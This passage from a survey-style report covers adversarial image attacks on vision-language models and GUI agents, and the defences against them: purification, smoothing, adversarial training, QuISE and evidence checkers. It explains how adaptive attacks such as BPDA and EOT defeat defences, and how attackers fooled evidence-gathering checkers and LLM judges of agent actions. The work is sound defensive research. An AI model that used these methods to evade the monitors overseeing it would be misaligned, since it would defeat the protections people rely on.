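A website's default image processing may leave much of a perturbation intact. Zhang and colleagues report that a screenshot of one of their altered pictures still misleads reverse image search. Heavy compression removes more of the perturbation but visibly degrades the picture.

Larger, smoother changes to an image can survive even extreme compression. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) used a generative model to alter what robots see, without the usual limit on how much each pixel can change. After compression at quality 10, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time on one robot model and 100% on another. Without an attack, the corresponding rates were 23% and 14%.

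Some defences that alter the image would be unusable on a full-screen image. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes one that resizes the image to a random square between 299 and 331 pixels wide, then pads it. In an image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a status label 84 pixels wide and 28 high would shrink to about 14 by 9, with roughly two pixels of width for each letter of "unpaid". Another defence, DPS, uses three cropped copies of the image, and a crop could leave out the status label.

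### Attackers who know the defence

As with smoothed confidence scores, a defence can look strong until an attacker takes account of it. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Raising a value from 195 to 196 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting image, which makes the model appear immune. But raising it from 195 to 201 moves the rounded value from 192 to 208, so a change of 6 becomes a change of 16. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find such changes by ignoring it when computing gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

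If the defence uses randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many random versions of the image, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). Attacks designed around a particular defence are called adaptive.

Adaptive attacks have a long record of success, which Zhang and colleagues review. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting altered images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and got around all seven that depended on obscured gradients. Tramèr and colleagues later broke all thirteen defences they examined.

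AI agents can now do some of this testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports that an agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in researchers' published code, which is more complicated. Those figures date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since.

Many tests still use an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard way to evaluate defences that alter CLIP's input or output without retraining the model. Even in these easier tests, *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) found that existing defences of this kind deteriorate sharply as attacks get stronger. It proposes adjusting the correction for each image according to how much the image's embedding shifts under noise. *ATAC* (2025), which corrects the embedding directly, reports some resistance to adaptive attacks.

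Knowing about a defence does not always help the attacker. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested an existing transfer attack, M-Attack, on four models after JPEG compression. The attack succeeded 38% of the time on average, with or without EOT.

Malik and colleagues added random noise to images before an ordinary LLaVA model processed them. This raised its performance under attack from near zero to about the level of specially trained models, even when the attacker used EOT to allow for the noise. But they say the noise does not protect against a fully informed white-box attacker. Adding a warning to the prompt that the image might be altered gave only marginal gains.

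### Purification with a generative model

Purification is meant to rebuild a clean image from the altered one. It adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. Too little noise leaves the perturbation working, and too much destroys details that the diffusion model cannot reliably restore.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffCAP, a method that chooses how much noise to add to each image. It adds noise in small steps, computes the embedding after each one, and stops when two consecutive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, which suggests that the image's meaning has stopped changing. A diffusion model then removes the noise. DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with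 2.3 for DiffPure, an earlier method that adds a fixed amount of noise.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy when the attacker does not know about the purification. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, and TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs.

| Defence | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
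| JPEG layer with trained settings | 68.8% | 45.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 67.3% | 66.0% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 70.3% | 68.5% | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffCAP nearly eliminates the effect of the attack, but the model then loses about a quarter of its correct answers on clean TextVQA images. That is a large loss for an office that uses the model to read invoices. A diffusion model fills in lost detail with something plausible, which for a blurred status line could be the wrong word.

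CLIPure barely protected LLaVA, whose accuracy on attacked VQAv2 images was 2.1%. CLIPure purifies only the encoder's summary embedding, so the attack probably still reached the language model through the individual patches.

Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against BPDA, with and without EOT, at a budget of 8/255. LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 was 69.9% on purified clean images, 65.4% under BPDA alone and 66.9% under BPDA with EOT. On TextVQA, the figures were 25.1%, 24.3% and 21.7%.

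These are some of the best results for any defence, but the attacks may have been too weak. Adding EOT should strengthen an attack on a randomised defence, yet it made this one less effective in four of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already questioned the common assumption that BPDA is the strongest adaptive attack on purification. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) is an attack designed specifically for diffusion models, and it causes errors in the purifier's estimates of the image at intermediate steps. Resistance to such an attack would be more convincing evidence.

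### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing can also prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change an answer. The system returns the model's most common answer across noisy copies of an image, rather than averaging confidence scores over them. A small perturbation shifts the whole collection of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't much change how often the model gives each answer.

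If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies would produce the winning answer, the answer cannot change as long as the perturbation's total size is below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts the share p into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. The total size, written ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, which differs from the per-pixel budget ε.

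The system can't test every possible copy, so it uses a cautious lower estimate of p. If that estimate is below one half, the standard procedure abstains. With 100 copies and 99.9% statistical confidence, at least 66 must agree before it gives an answer.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extended this method from labels to written answers. A second language model groups answers that mean the same thing, so "paid" and "the invoice has been paid" count as votes for one answer. The second model may make mistakes. If there are only two possible meanings and it confuses them at a rate e, the corrected share is

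p = (q − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

where q is the cautious estimate from the grouped votes. For q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is about 0.94. When q is above one half, it remains a safe estimate even if e is unknown, as long as e is below one half.

The guarantee covers only very small changes. The table gives the best case, in which all copies agree, for a 224 by 224 pixel image and the noise level Seferis and colleagues used (σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1).

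| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Guaranteed radius R | Equal change to every pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.5/255 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.8/255 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 1.1/255 |

A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a total size of about 12.2, far outside the guarantee. In larger images, the same change to each pixel adds up to a larger total, which is even further outside it. More noise would extend the radius, but at σ = 0.5 the noise already has a standard deviation of half the full brightness range, and few models could read an invoice with that much noise added.

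The guarantee also does not ensure that the answer is right. If noise makes the model consistently read "unpaid" as "paid", smoothing certifies the wrong answer.

Speed is less of an obstacle to smoothing than it used to be. On four data-centre GPUs, Seferis and colleagues processed 100 copies in 2.8 seconds and 1,000 in about 38 seconds. Using 100 copies gave about 60% of the radius obtained with 1,000. They tested whether LLaVA 1.6 kept refusing harmful requests, so their experiments don't show how smoothing affects factual answers about images.

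### Adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks while it learns. For each training example, an inner step finds the perturbation δ that most increases the model's loss, and an outer step adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that loss:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ; image + δ, question, correct answer) ]

Developers can apply adversarial training to the vision encoder alone. FARE, for example, retrains CLIP on attacked images while keeping its embeddings close to the original ones, so that the retrained encoder can replace the ordinary one in an existing model. Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead built a new LLaVA model around an encoder that was adversarially trained from the start on a web-scale collection of images and captions. They then tried adversarial training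 on the rest of the model too.

The table shows average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks, then on TextVQA alone. The attacker had full access to the finished model and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and used the stronger procedure that had reduced ordinary LLaVA's accuracy to zero.

| Version of LLaVA | Average, clean | Average, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
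| Ordinary CLIP encoder | 54.6% | 0% | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE encoder | 48.5% | 14.2% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Encoder with web-scale adversarial training | 51.9% | 25.9% | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| The same encoder, rest of the model also trained on attacks | 49.4% | 30.2% | 36.3% | 18.4% |
| Ordinary CLIP encoder, rest of the model trained on attacks | 36.5% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

As the last row shows, training the language part on attacked images made the model worse on clean images and no better under attack when its encoder was fragile. Updating the robust encoder during this later training also weakened it against strong attacks.

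These results are more reliable than those for most image treatments, because the defence is in the model's weights and the attacker computed gradients through it. But even the best model in the table got about 70% of answers wrong under attack. Most of the expense is also in the original training, so an office can't add this defence to a commercial model.

### How far pessimism is justified

Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable in the near future to the basic transfer attacks that have worked for a decade. They argue that adversarial training scales poorly, reduces accuracy on clean images and does not protect against other kinds of attack. They add that the guarantees from smoothing usually cover only perturbations smaller than the largest a person would fail to notice, which agrees with the calculation above.

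The newer results qualify part of this. Web-scale adversarial training of the encoder lowered LLaVA's clean accuracy by less than three points on average, and the fully trained model did about equally well against attacks computed in other ways. Those attacks were still perturbations, and the training does nothing to help a model detect a false PAID stamp.

Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker who keeps trying could get past even a defence that stops 95% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. A defence's success rate on single attempts can therefore overstate the protection it provides.

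Defences look more promising against attackers who have only public encoders. Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against a transfer attack designed to make MiniGPT-4 describe a scene of the attacker's choosing, and scored how closely the answers matched the attacker's text. DiffCAP's purification lowered the average score from 0.73 to 0.47, close to the 0.42 for unaltered images. But this attacker did not know about the purification. The evidence supports using such defences to make attacks harder, but not relying on them where one wrong answer would have serious consequences.

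### How QuISE handles false text

None of the defences above is meant for readable false words in an image. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, August 2026) proposes replacing such words before trusting the answer. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models.

They first tested what makes false text effective, using 600 attacked images and two open models. Accuracy was 57% with the false text and 89% without it. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing the text's appearance raised accuracy only to 65%, while changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 87%. In a further experiment, replacement words irrelevant to the question had little influence, whether or not they matched the picture.

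QuISE therefore does not try to decide which text is false. It looks for text that could affect the answer and tests whether the answer survives without it:

1. The model answers the question about the original image, lists the text it can see, and a separate text-recognition program locates that text.
2. Given the question and the list, the model selects every piece of text that might influence its answer. QuISE leaves all other text alone.
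3. An image editor removes the selected text. The model compares words from a fixed list of abstract terms with the question and the text-free picture, and rejects any that might be relevant to either.
4. QuISE makes two edited copies of the image, putting different irrelevant words where the selected text was.
5. The model answers the question about both copies. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. If they differ, or if either is empty or a refusal, it returns the original answer.

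The last step is meant to preserve text that the user needs. If someone asks for an invoice number and QuISE has replaced it with two unrelated words, the model will probably give two different answers, and QuISE will return its original reading.

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked images for each model, including the sticky-note photographs from *SCAM*.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | With QuISE | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
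|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

*Errors corrected are the share of errors caused by the attack.*

Asking the model to inspect the image for suspicious text before answering corrected only 19% to 29% of these errors and made 2% to 13% of the right answers wrong. The attention-head repair for CLIP corrected 58% on the same images, but it was tested on a different kind of model.

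QuISE turned no right answers into wrong ones in 9,006 predictions about clean pictures that required no reading. But on clean images where the answer was in the text, Qwen2.5-VL with QuISE kept only about 80% of its usual score. It kept 40% with a single edited copy and no check for agreement, so the second copy helps a great deal. Still, losing a fifth of the score on unaltered text would be a serious drawback in an office.

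### A false line on a screen

Lu and colleagues didn't test screenshots, where QuISE faces a harder problem. In most of their attack images, the picture shows the true answer, so the answer remains once the text is gone. On an invoice, the true answer is also text, so it would be lost with the rest.

Suppose an invoice is printed with the status "unpaid" but has a forged PAID stamp, and there is no other evidence of whether it was paid. If an agent asks the model whether the invoice has been paid, the answer depends on which text the model selects as influential.

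| Text selected for replacement | Status left on the edited copies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The stamp | "Unpaid" | "Unpaid", which is correct |
| The printed status | PAID | "Paid", which is false |
| Both | None | A guess, or the original answer |
| Neither | Both | The original answer |

Selecting both lines would correctly follow the instructions, since both bear on the question. The model would then have to answer without evidence. If it declined or gave two different answers, QuISE would return the original answer, which may be the false "paid" that the office wanted to avoid.

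Agreement between the copies is also weak evidence when only two answers are possible. If the model guesses "paid" 80% of the time and the guesses are independent, its answers for the two copies will match 68% of the time, and both will be "paid" 64% of the time. Two guesses at an invoice number would almost never match. The 80% figure for clean text comes from open-ended questions, so the loss could be larger for a yes-or-no question about status.

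Other text may still lead the model to the right answer. For example, a balance due that the model hadn't selected would remain on both copies. But a screen can contain dozens of relevant lines, and the same model that the false text may mislead also chooses which lines to replace. An attacker who knew about QuISE could exploit this, and Lu and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

Like the system that Qi and colleagues built for false video captions, QuISE can't tell which of two conflicting lines of text is true.

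### Whether defences restore doubt

Most of these experiments measure only whether the model answers correctly. Malik and colleagues, Fu and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues report accuracy, caption quality or similar scores, but not calibration. *PrivMark* counts refusals, but its perturbation causes them, so compression makes the model less likely to refuse. The earlier experiments with compression and smoothing tested whether these defences protected a confidence score, not whether they made the model's wording more cautious.

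This omission matters because two defences with the same accuracy can lead to very different numbers of false statements. If each lets an agent read 60 of 100 altered invoices correctly, the agent might make false statements about all of the other 40 with one defence, but about only 5 with the other, saying that it can't determine the status of the remaining 35.

Smoothing can abstain when the votes are too evenly split, which gives the surrounding software a warning signal. QuISE discards a similar signal. If the model answers "paid" on the original invoice but declines to answer on both edited copies, its answer probably depends entirely on the text that QuISE replaced. The system could show the user that text and ask where it came from, rather than return "paid".

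## Tests of checks around the model

An office can also limit the harm from a false reading without changing the model or its images. It can control what the model reads first, repeat the question, compare the answer with other records, or ask a person to approve the result. Each check helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason the model did.

### Describing the image before reading other text

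Text sent with an image can make claims about it, as when someone emails an invoice and writes that it "has already been settled". In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested how such text affects a model's answers about an image. They used 499 pictures of odd scenes, such as ice cream in a microwave, and 499 ordinary photographs, and paired each image with a question and a sentence. For the odd scenes, the false sentence described what people would normally expect to see.

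GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of the questions about odd scenes correctly from the image alone, but 7.9% when it also had the false sentence. The table shows how much each remedy helped.

| Method | Model calls | Accuracy with false text |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text together | 1 | 7.9% |
| Describe the image, then answer in a second call | 2 | 11.8% |
| Describe the image and answer in the same call | 1 | 24.5% |
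| Draft an answer, then verify and revise it | 2 | 43.9% |
| Warn that the text may be fabricated | 1 | 48.5% |
| List the visual evidence and the text's claims separately | 1 | 73.5% |
| Describe the image without seeing the text, then weigh the two | 2 | 84.2% |

In the most accurate method, the first call describes the image and gives a confidence score. The second call receives the question, the description and the text, but not the image. If the description and the text conflict, the model is instructed to favour the description when confidence is above 0.7, and may rely on the text when confidence is below 0.4. This method took about 1.5 times as long as a single call. Listing the evidence separately needs only one call, so it may be a better trade-off. The verifying call did worse than either, perhaps because it received the false text again, along with a draft that the text had already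 influenced.

Part of the improvement may come from clarifying the questions. Many ask what is usual, such as what food people usually heat in a microwave, but the scoring accepts only what the picture shows. "Leftovers" is a reasonable answer, yet it counts as wrong. The two most successful methods tell the model to answer for the specific image, while the three least successful do not.

A closer comparison keeps the two calls but includes the false text in the first. GPT-5.1 then scored 63.7%, about 20 points lower than when the text was withheld. Withholding the text helped four other models by 3 to 8 points and made Kimi-K2.5 worse. This comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of withholding the text, because the prompt that showed the text also encouraged the model to use it.

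The size of the problem also depends on which model writes the false text. Gemini wrote the original sentences, and Lai and Huang had GPT-4o rewrite them for 100 unusual scenes. On the rewritten sentences, GPT-5.1 scored 68% with the image and text together and 85% with the two-call method. The other three models tested on these sentences scored higher with the image and text together.

### Text beside the image and text inside it

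These results apply only partly to a PAID stamp. The two-call method depends on keeping the text out of the first call, which is impossible when the text is in the picture. The first call's description would probably include the stamp, and the second call could then treat it as visual evidence.

Moving text into an image can also change the text's effect. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) put the prompt's words inside the picture and found that this changed the models' answers, while control images with similar layout changes but no text gave nearly the same results as the originals. Words inside a picture have no separate place in the order of text and image, and earlier work summarised in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) found that this order affects how often models follow a misleading description.

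A model could still list visual evidence and written claims separately. This could help with a sticky note beside a clock, but on an invoice, the printed status and the stamp are both written claims. The list might at least expose the conflict between them, though nobody has tested this. Lu and colleagues note that models tend to treat text in an image as evidence, so a model might list the stamp as visual evidence.

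### Asking in several ways

The text-based defence in *PDA* asks about an image in several ways and combines the answers. A language model writes five versions of the user's question and splits each into three simpler ones. It does this without the image, so an altered picture cannot influence the questions. The multimodal model answers all 15 simpler questions, the language model combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five determines the final answer.

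For an invoice, the simpler questions might be whether there is a balance due, whether the page gives a payment date and whether it contains the word "unpaid". These questions direct the model to different parts of the page, whereas repeating "is it paid?" five times does not.

On general questions about photographs, perturbations of 2/255 reduced the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 from 86% to 45%. The full method raised it to 75%, while sampling several answers to the same question and taking a vote raised it only to 49%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 87%.

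The researchers also tested attacks that averaged over the method's possible rewordings and simpler questions. Accuracy stayed between 70% and 74%, but the attacks were probably weak. Averaging over both should be at least as effective as averaging over one, yet it reduced accuracy less. Undefended LLaVA also kept 39% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, while the stronger attack by Malik and colleagues reduced it to zero at the same budget on a similar set of benchmarks.

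For perturbations transferred to commercial models, the method raised accuracy from 81% to 90% on GPT-5, from 82% to 88% on Claude and from 76% to 86% on Gemini. The results don't include these models' accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from countering the attack.

The full method took 15.5 seconds per image, compared with 4.5 without it. A shorter version that only rewords the question and takes a vote took 5.5 seconds but helped less on general questions.

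Voting works best when errors are independent. If each of five answers has a 30% chance of being "paid" when the truth is "unpaid", the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time, but if one misreading determines all five, the chance stays at 30%. Agents repeat errors across readings even without an attacker. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) found that a model reading screens misread largely the same elements each time.

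Rewording should therefore catch attacks tied to one question, such as VMA, more often than attacks that change what the whole image appears to show. *PDA* returns the majority answer even after a three-to-two vote. An office's invoice system could make better use of that disagreement by stopping and referring the invoice to a person.

### Comparing the screen with the page's data

If a web page's underlying data contains "unpaid" and the agent reads "paid" from the screenshot, the difference could expose an altered image.

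Sometimes the data is out of date. On 38 live websites, *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* found 225 elements whose data differed from what was on the screen. Some were tickers or clocks that had changed within seconds. When the data contained an old value, four open models followed it 38% to 88% of the time, although they could read the screen correctly when given only that.

The researchers compared three safeguards on short browser tasks with false page data. The first was an instruction to the agent to prefer the screen over the page data. The other two cropped the chosen element from the screenshot and checked whether it matched the user's goal. If it didn't, one of these blocked the action and the other searched the screen for a better match.

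| Safeguard | Clicks that followed the false data | Tasks that went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% |
| Prompt to prefer the screen | 92–97% | 95–100% |
| Check and refuse | 22–38% | 96–100% |
| Check and search again | 28–43% | 56–75% |

*Ranges cover four open models, and a refusal counts as a task that went wrong.*

The prompt failed because the agents had to choose elements by their position in the list of page data. Prompts also worked inconsistently against planted instructions in VPI-Bench. Refusing took one extra model query per action, while searching again took about two, or three to five on crowded phone screens.

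These safeguards all assume that the screen is right. If the screenshot has been altered, they could favour the attacker's version over correct data. An office worried about both altered screenshots and wrong page data should treat any disagreement between the two as a reason to stop, rather than decide in advance which to trust. The experiment gives some support for using page data when the image is poor. When the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screen, accuracy fell to between 54% and 59%, and correct page data raised it to between 95% and 100%.

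Reading a whole page's raw data can take up to 800,000 tokens, according to *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), although compressed versions can need only about a thousand. Ordinary software could instead fetch just the status field. But the data for a scanned invoice may contain only an image's filename, and a false banner could appear in both the data and the screenshot.

### Requiring evidence before an action

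Zhang, Zheng and Yang built a system that checks an agent's actions without accepting the agent's own statements as evidence. For each action, the system lists the facts that must be true. Separate programs look for those facts in the page data, in text recognised from the image and in the accessibility data that screen readers use. The system then follows fixed rules to allow the action, block it or ask the user.

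In 200 constructed tasks, the system stopped all 140 unsafe actions and completed all 60 harmless tasks. In 120 browser tasks, it also let no unsafe actions through, but completed only 86% of the legitimate tasks. Checking the evidence took less than 200 milliseconds per task in the first test.

When attackers directly targeted the programs that gather evidence for the system, 15% of unsafe actions initially got through. After the researchers made four repairs, none of 1,700 did. But when the system consulted only one source, 40% of attacks based on false beliefs succeeded. A coordinated attack on sources without the repairs produced false evidence in all 100 attempts.

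Independence matters here too. If two checks wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is

chance of a false pass = a × b

Two checks that each fail 5% of the time would both fail 0.25% of the time if their failures were independent, but 5% of the time if the same alteration always misled both. Text recognition is a less independent check than looking up the payment in the bank ledger, because it reads the same altered screenshot.

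When asked to judge the actions, GPT-5.4 approved 99% of the unsafe ones, and the best of four improved versions of this check still approved 79%. The second-model checker that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested also became unreliable once an attacker had full access to it.

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster check, which takes about 14 milliseconds per click. The check has two parts, either of which can block the click. One compares the area under the click with examples of permitted and restricted buttons, and the other compares the agent's reasoning with examples of acceptable and dangerous intentions.

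On 260 screenshots from professional software, this check caught 87.4% of wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of correct ones. Three quarters of the test clicks were wrong, so false alarms made up a smaller share of all alarms than they would in normal use. If only 1 in 100 clicks were wrong, about 93% of alarms would be false. The check blocked a simple attack that swapped two buttons in the screenshot, but the researchers did not test attacks designed to fool the check itself. It also ignores typed text, so it would not examine a written report that an invoice is paid.

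### Searching with the altered picture

An outside source is not an independent check if the search for it starts from the altered image. Google's reverse image search identified the photograph of Donald Trump that Zhang and colleagues used, but returned results about Elon Musk after they altered it to match Musk.

In a second example, they altered a photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy to match an AI-generated person. Google, Yandex and Bing then returned only generic results. Such results would not correct an agent's mistake, though they would not confirm a particular falsehood either. The researchers give examples rather than success rates, so it is unclear how often either failure would occur.

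Searching by text can avoid this problem. In the news experiments, models found the right person when the question led them to read the headline and look up the article. Similarly, an office should search its ledger using the invoice number from its own purchase order, because an agent that reads the number from the altered image may retrieve the record of a different, paid invoice.

### Signed records of an image's origin

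A signed record can show whether an image has changed since a particular device or organisation signed it. The signer's software computes a short code, called a hash, from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the hash. Even changing one pixel's value by a single step will almost certainly produce a different hash.

Ordinary resizing or compression also changes the hash. A useful system therefore needs signed records of permitted edits, or cryptographic proofs that the new picture came from the signed original through those edits. The record can show who captured or edited the file if the keys are secure and people know who owns them.

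A valid signature cannot show that an image's content is true. A supplier can sign an invoice that gives the wrong balance. Someone can photograph a forged invoice with a camera that signs its pictures, and the signature will be valid. An attacker could sign an altered image with their own key, so the recipient must check whose signature it is. A missing signature proves little while most ordinary images lack one.

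Zhang and colleagues mention such records as a hypothetical solution but did not test them. A signature from the office's computer would show that an agent's screenshot matched the screen, but not that the web page's content was true.

### Reasoning, abstention and human approval

Zhang and colleagues also suggest having models explain their reasoning, because longer answers sometimes named the false product or medicine, which helps a reader notice the error. However, extra reasoning made some models easier to mislead. Unattended software could compare the supplier and invoice number in the explanation with the purchase order, but it would miss a status that the model misread consistently.

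An agent also needs a way to stop, so *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) adds an instruction to report failure when a request contradicts itself or its target does not match the screen. This can help only if the model detects the conflict. Lai and Huang recommend that deployed systems consider asking for clarification or abstaining when images are ambiguous or deceptive, but they did not score abstention as a desirable outcome. Refusing can also stop an agent unnecessarily. When the page data was false, the browser safeguard that refused actions blocked 59% to 77% of them, including some that the other safeguard could have corrected.

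Whether to involve a person depends on the cost of an error. Suppose wrongly reporting an invoice as paid leads to a $200 late fee, and a clerk's check costs $5 and always finds the error. The check is worthwhile if the chance of error is above 2.5%, because 5 ÷ 200 = 0.025. The decision should not rest on the agent's stated confidence alone, because an altered image may have raised it.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang recommend human confirmation for payments, deletions, credentials and messages to outsiders. The office would have to add reports that an invoice is paid to this list, since they never trigger a payment check. The clerk should also see the invoice and the ledger, because someone who sees only the agent's summary can't notice that the image still reads "unpaid".

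### Which errors each check would catch

The table applies these checks to an unpaid invoice that the agent is about to report as paid. The middle columns show expected results based on how each check works, since none of the experiments used this exact case.

| Check | Error it could catch | Error it could miss | Tested against an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the invoice before reading the email | A false claim in the email | A PAID stamp on the invoice | With false text, but no attacker who adapted to the method |
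| Ask in several ways | A perturbation tied to one question | A forged stamp, or a misreading that affects every answer | Yes, including attacks that allowed for rewording, though probably weak ones |
| Compare with page data | An altered screenshot when the data contains "unpaid" | A false banner in both, or a scanned invoice | With false page data, but not altered screenshots |
| Look up the purchase order's invoice number in the ledger | A misread status, a forged stamp or the wrong invoice | A false or outdated ledger entry | Not directly, though attackers tested a similar evidence system |
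| Reverse image search | A known picture used out of context | A perturbation that also misleads the search | Yes, and it failed in the published examples |
| Check the supplier's signature | A change made after signing | A false invoice that the supplier signed | Only proposed |
| Read the agent's reasoning | A wrong supplier or invoice number | A consistent misreading of the status | Only proposed as a defence |
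| Have a clerk inspect the invoice | A perturbation that leaves "unpaid" readable to people | A convincing forged stamp | Recommended, but not tested in these studies |
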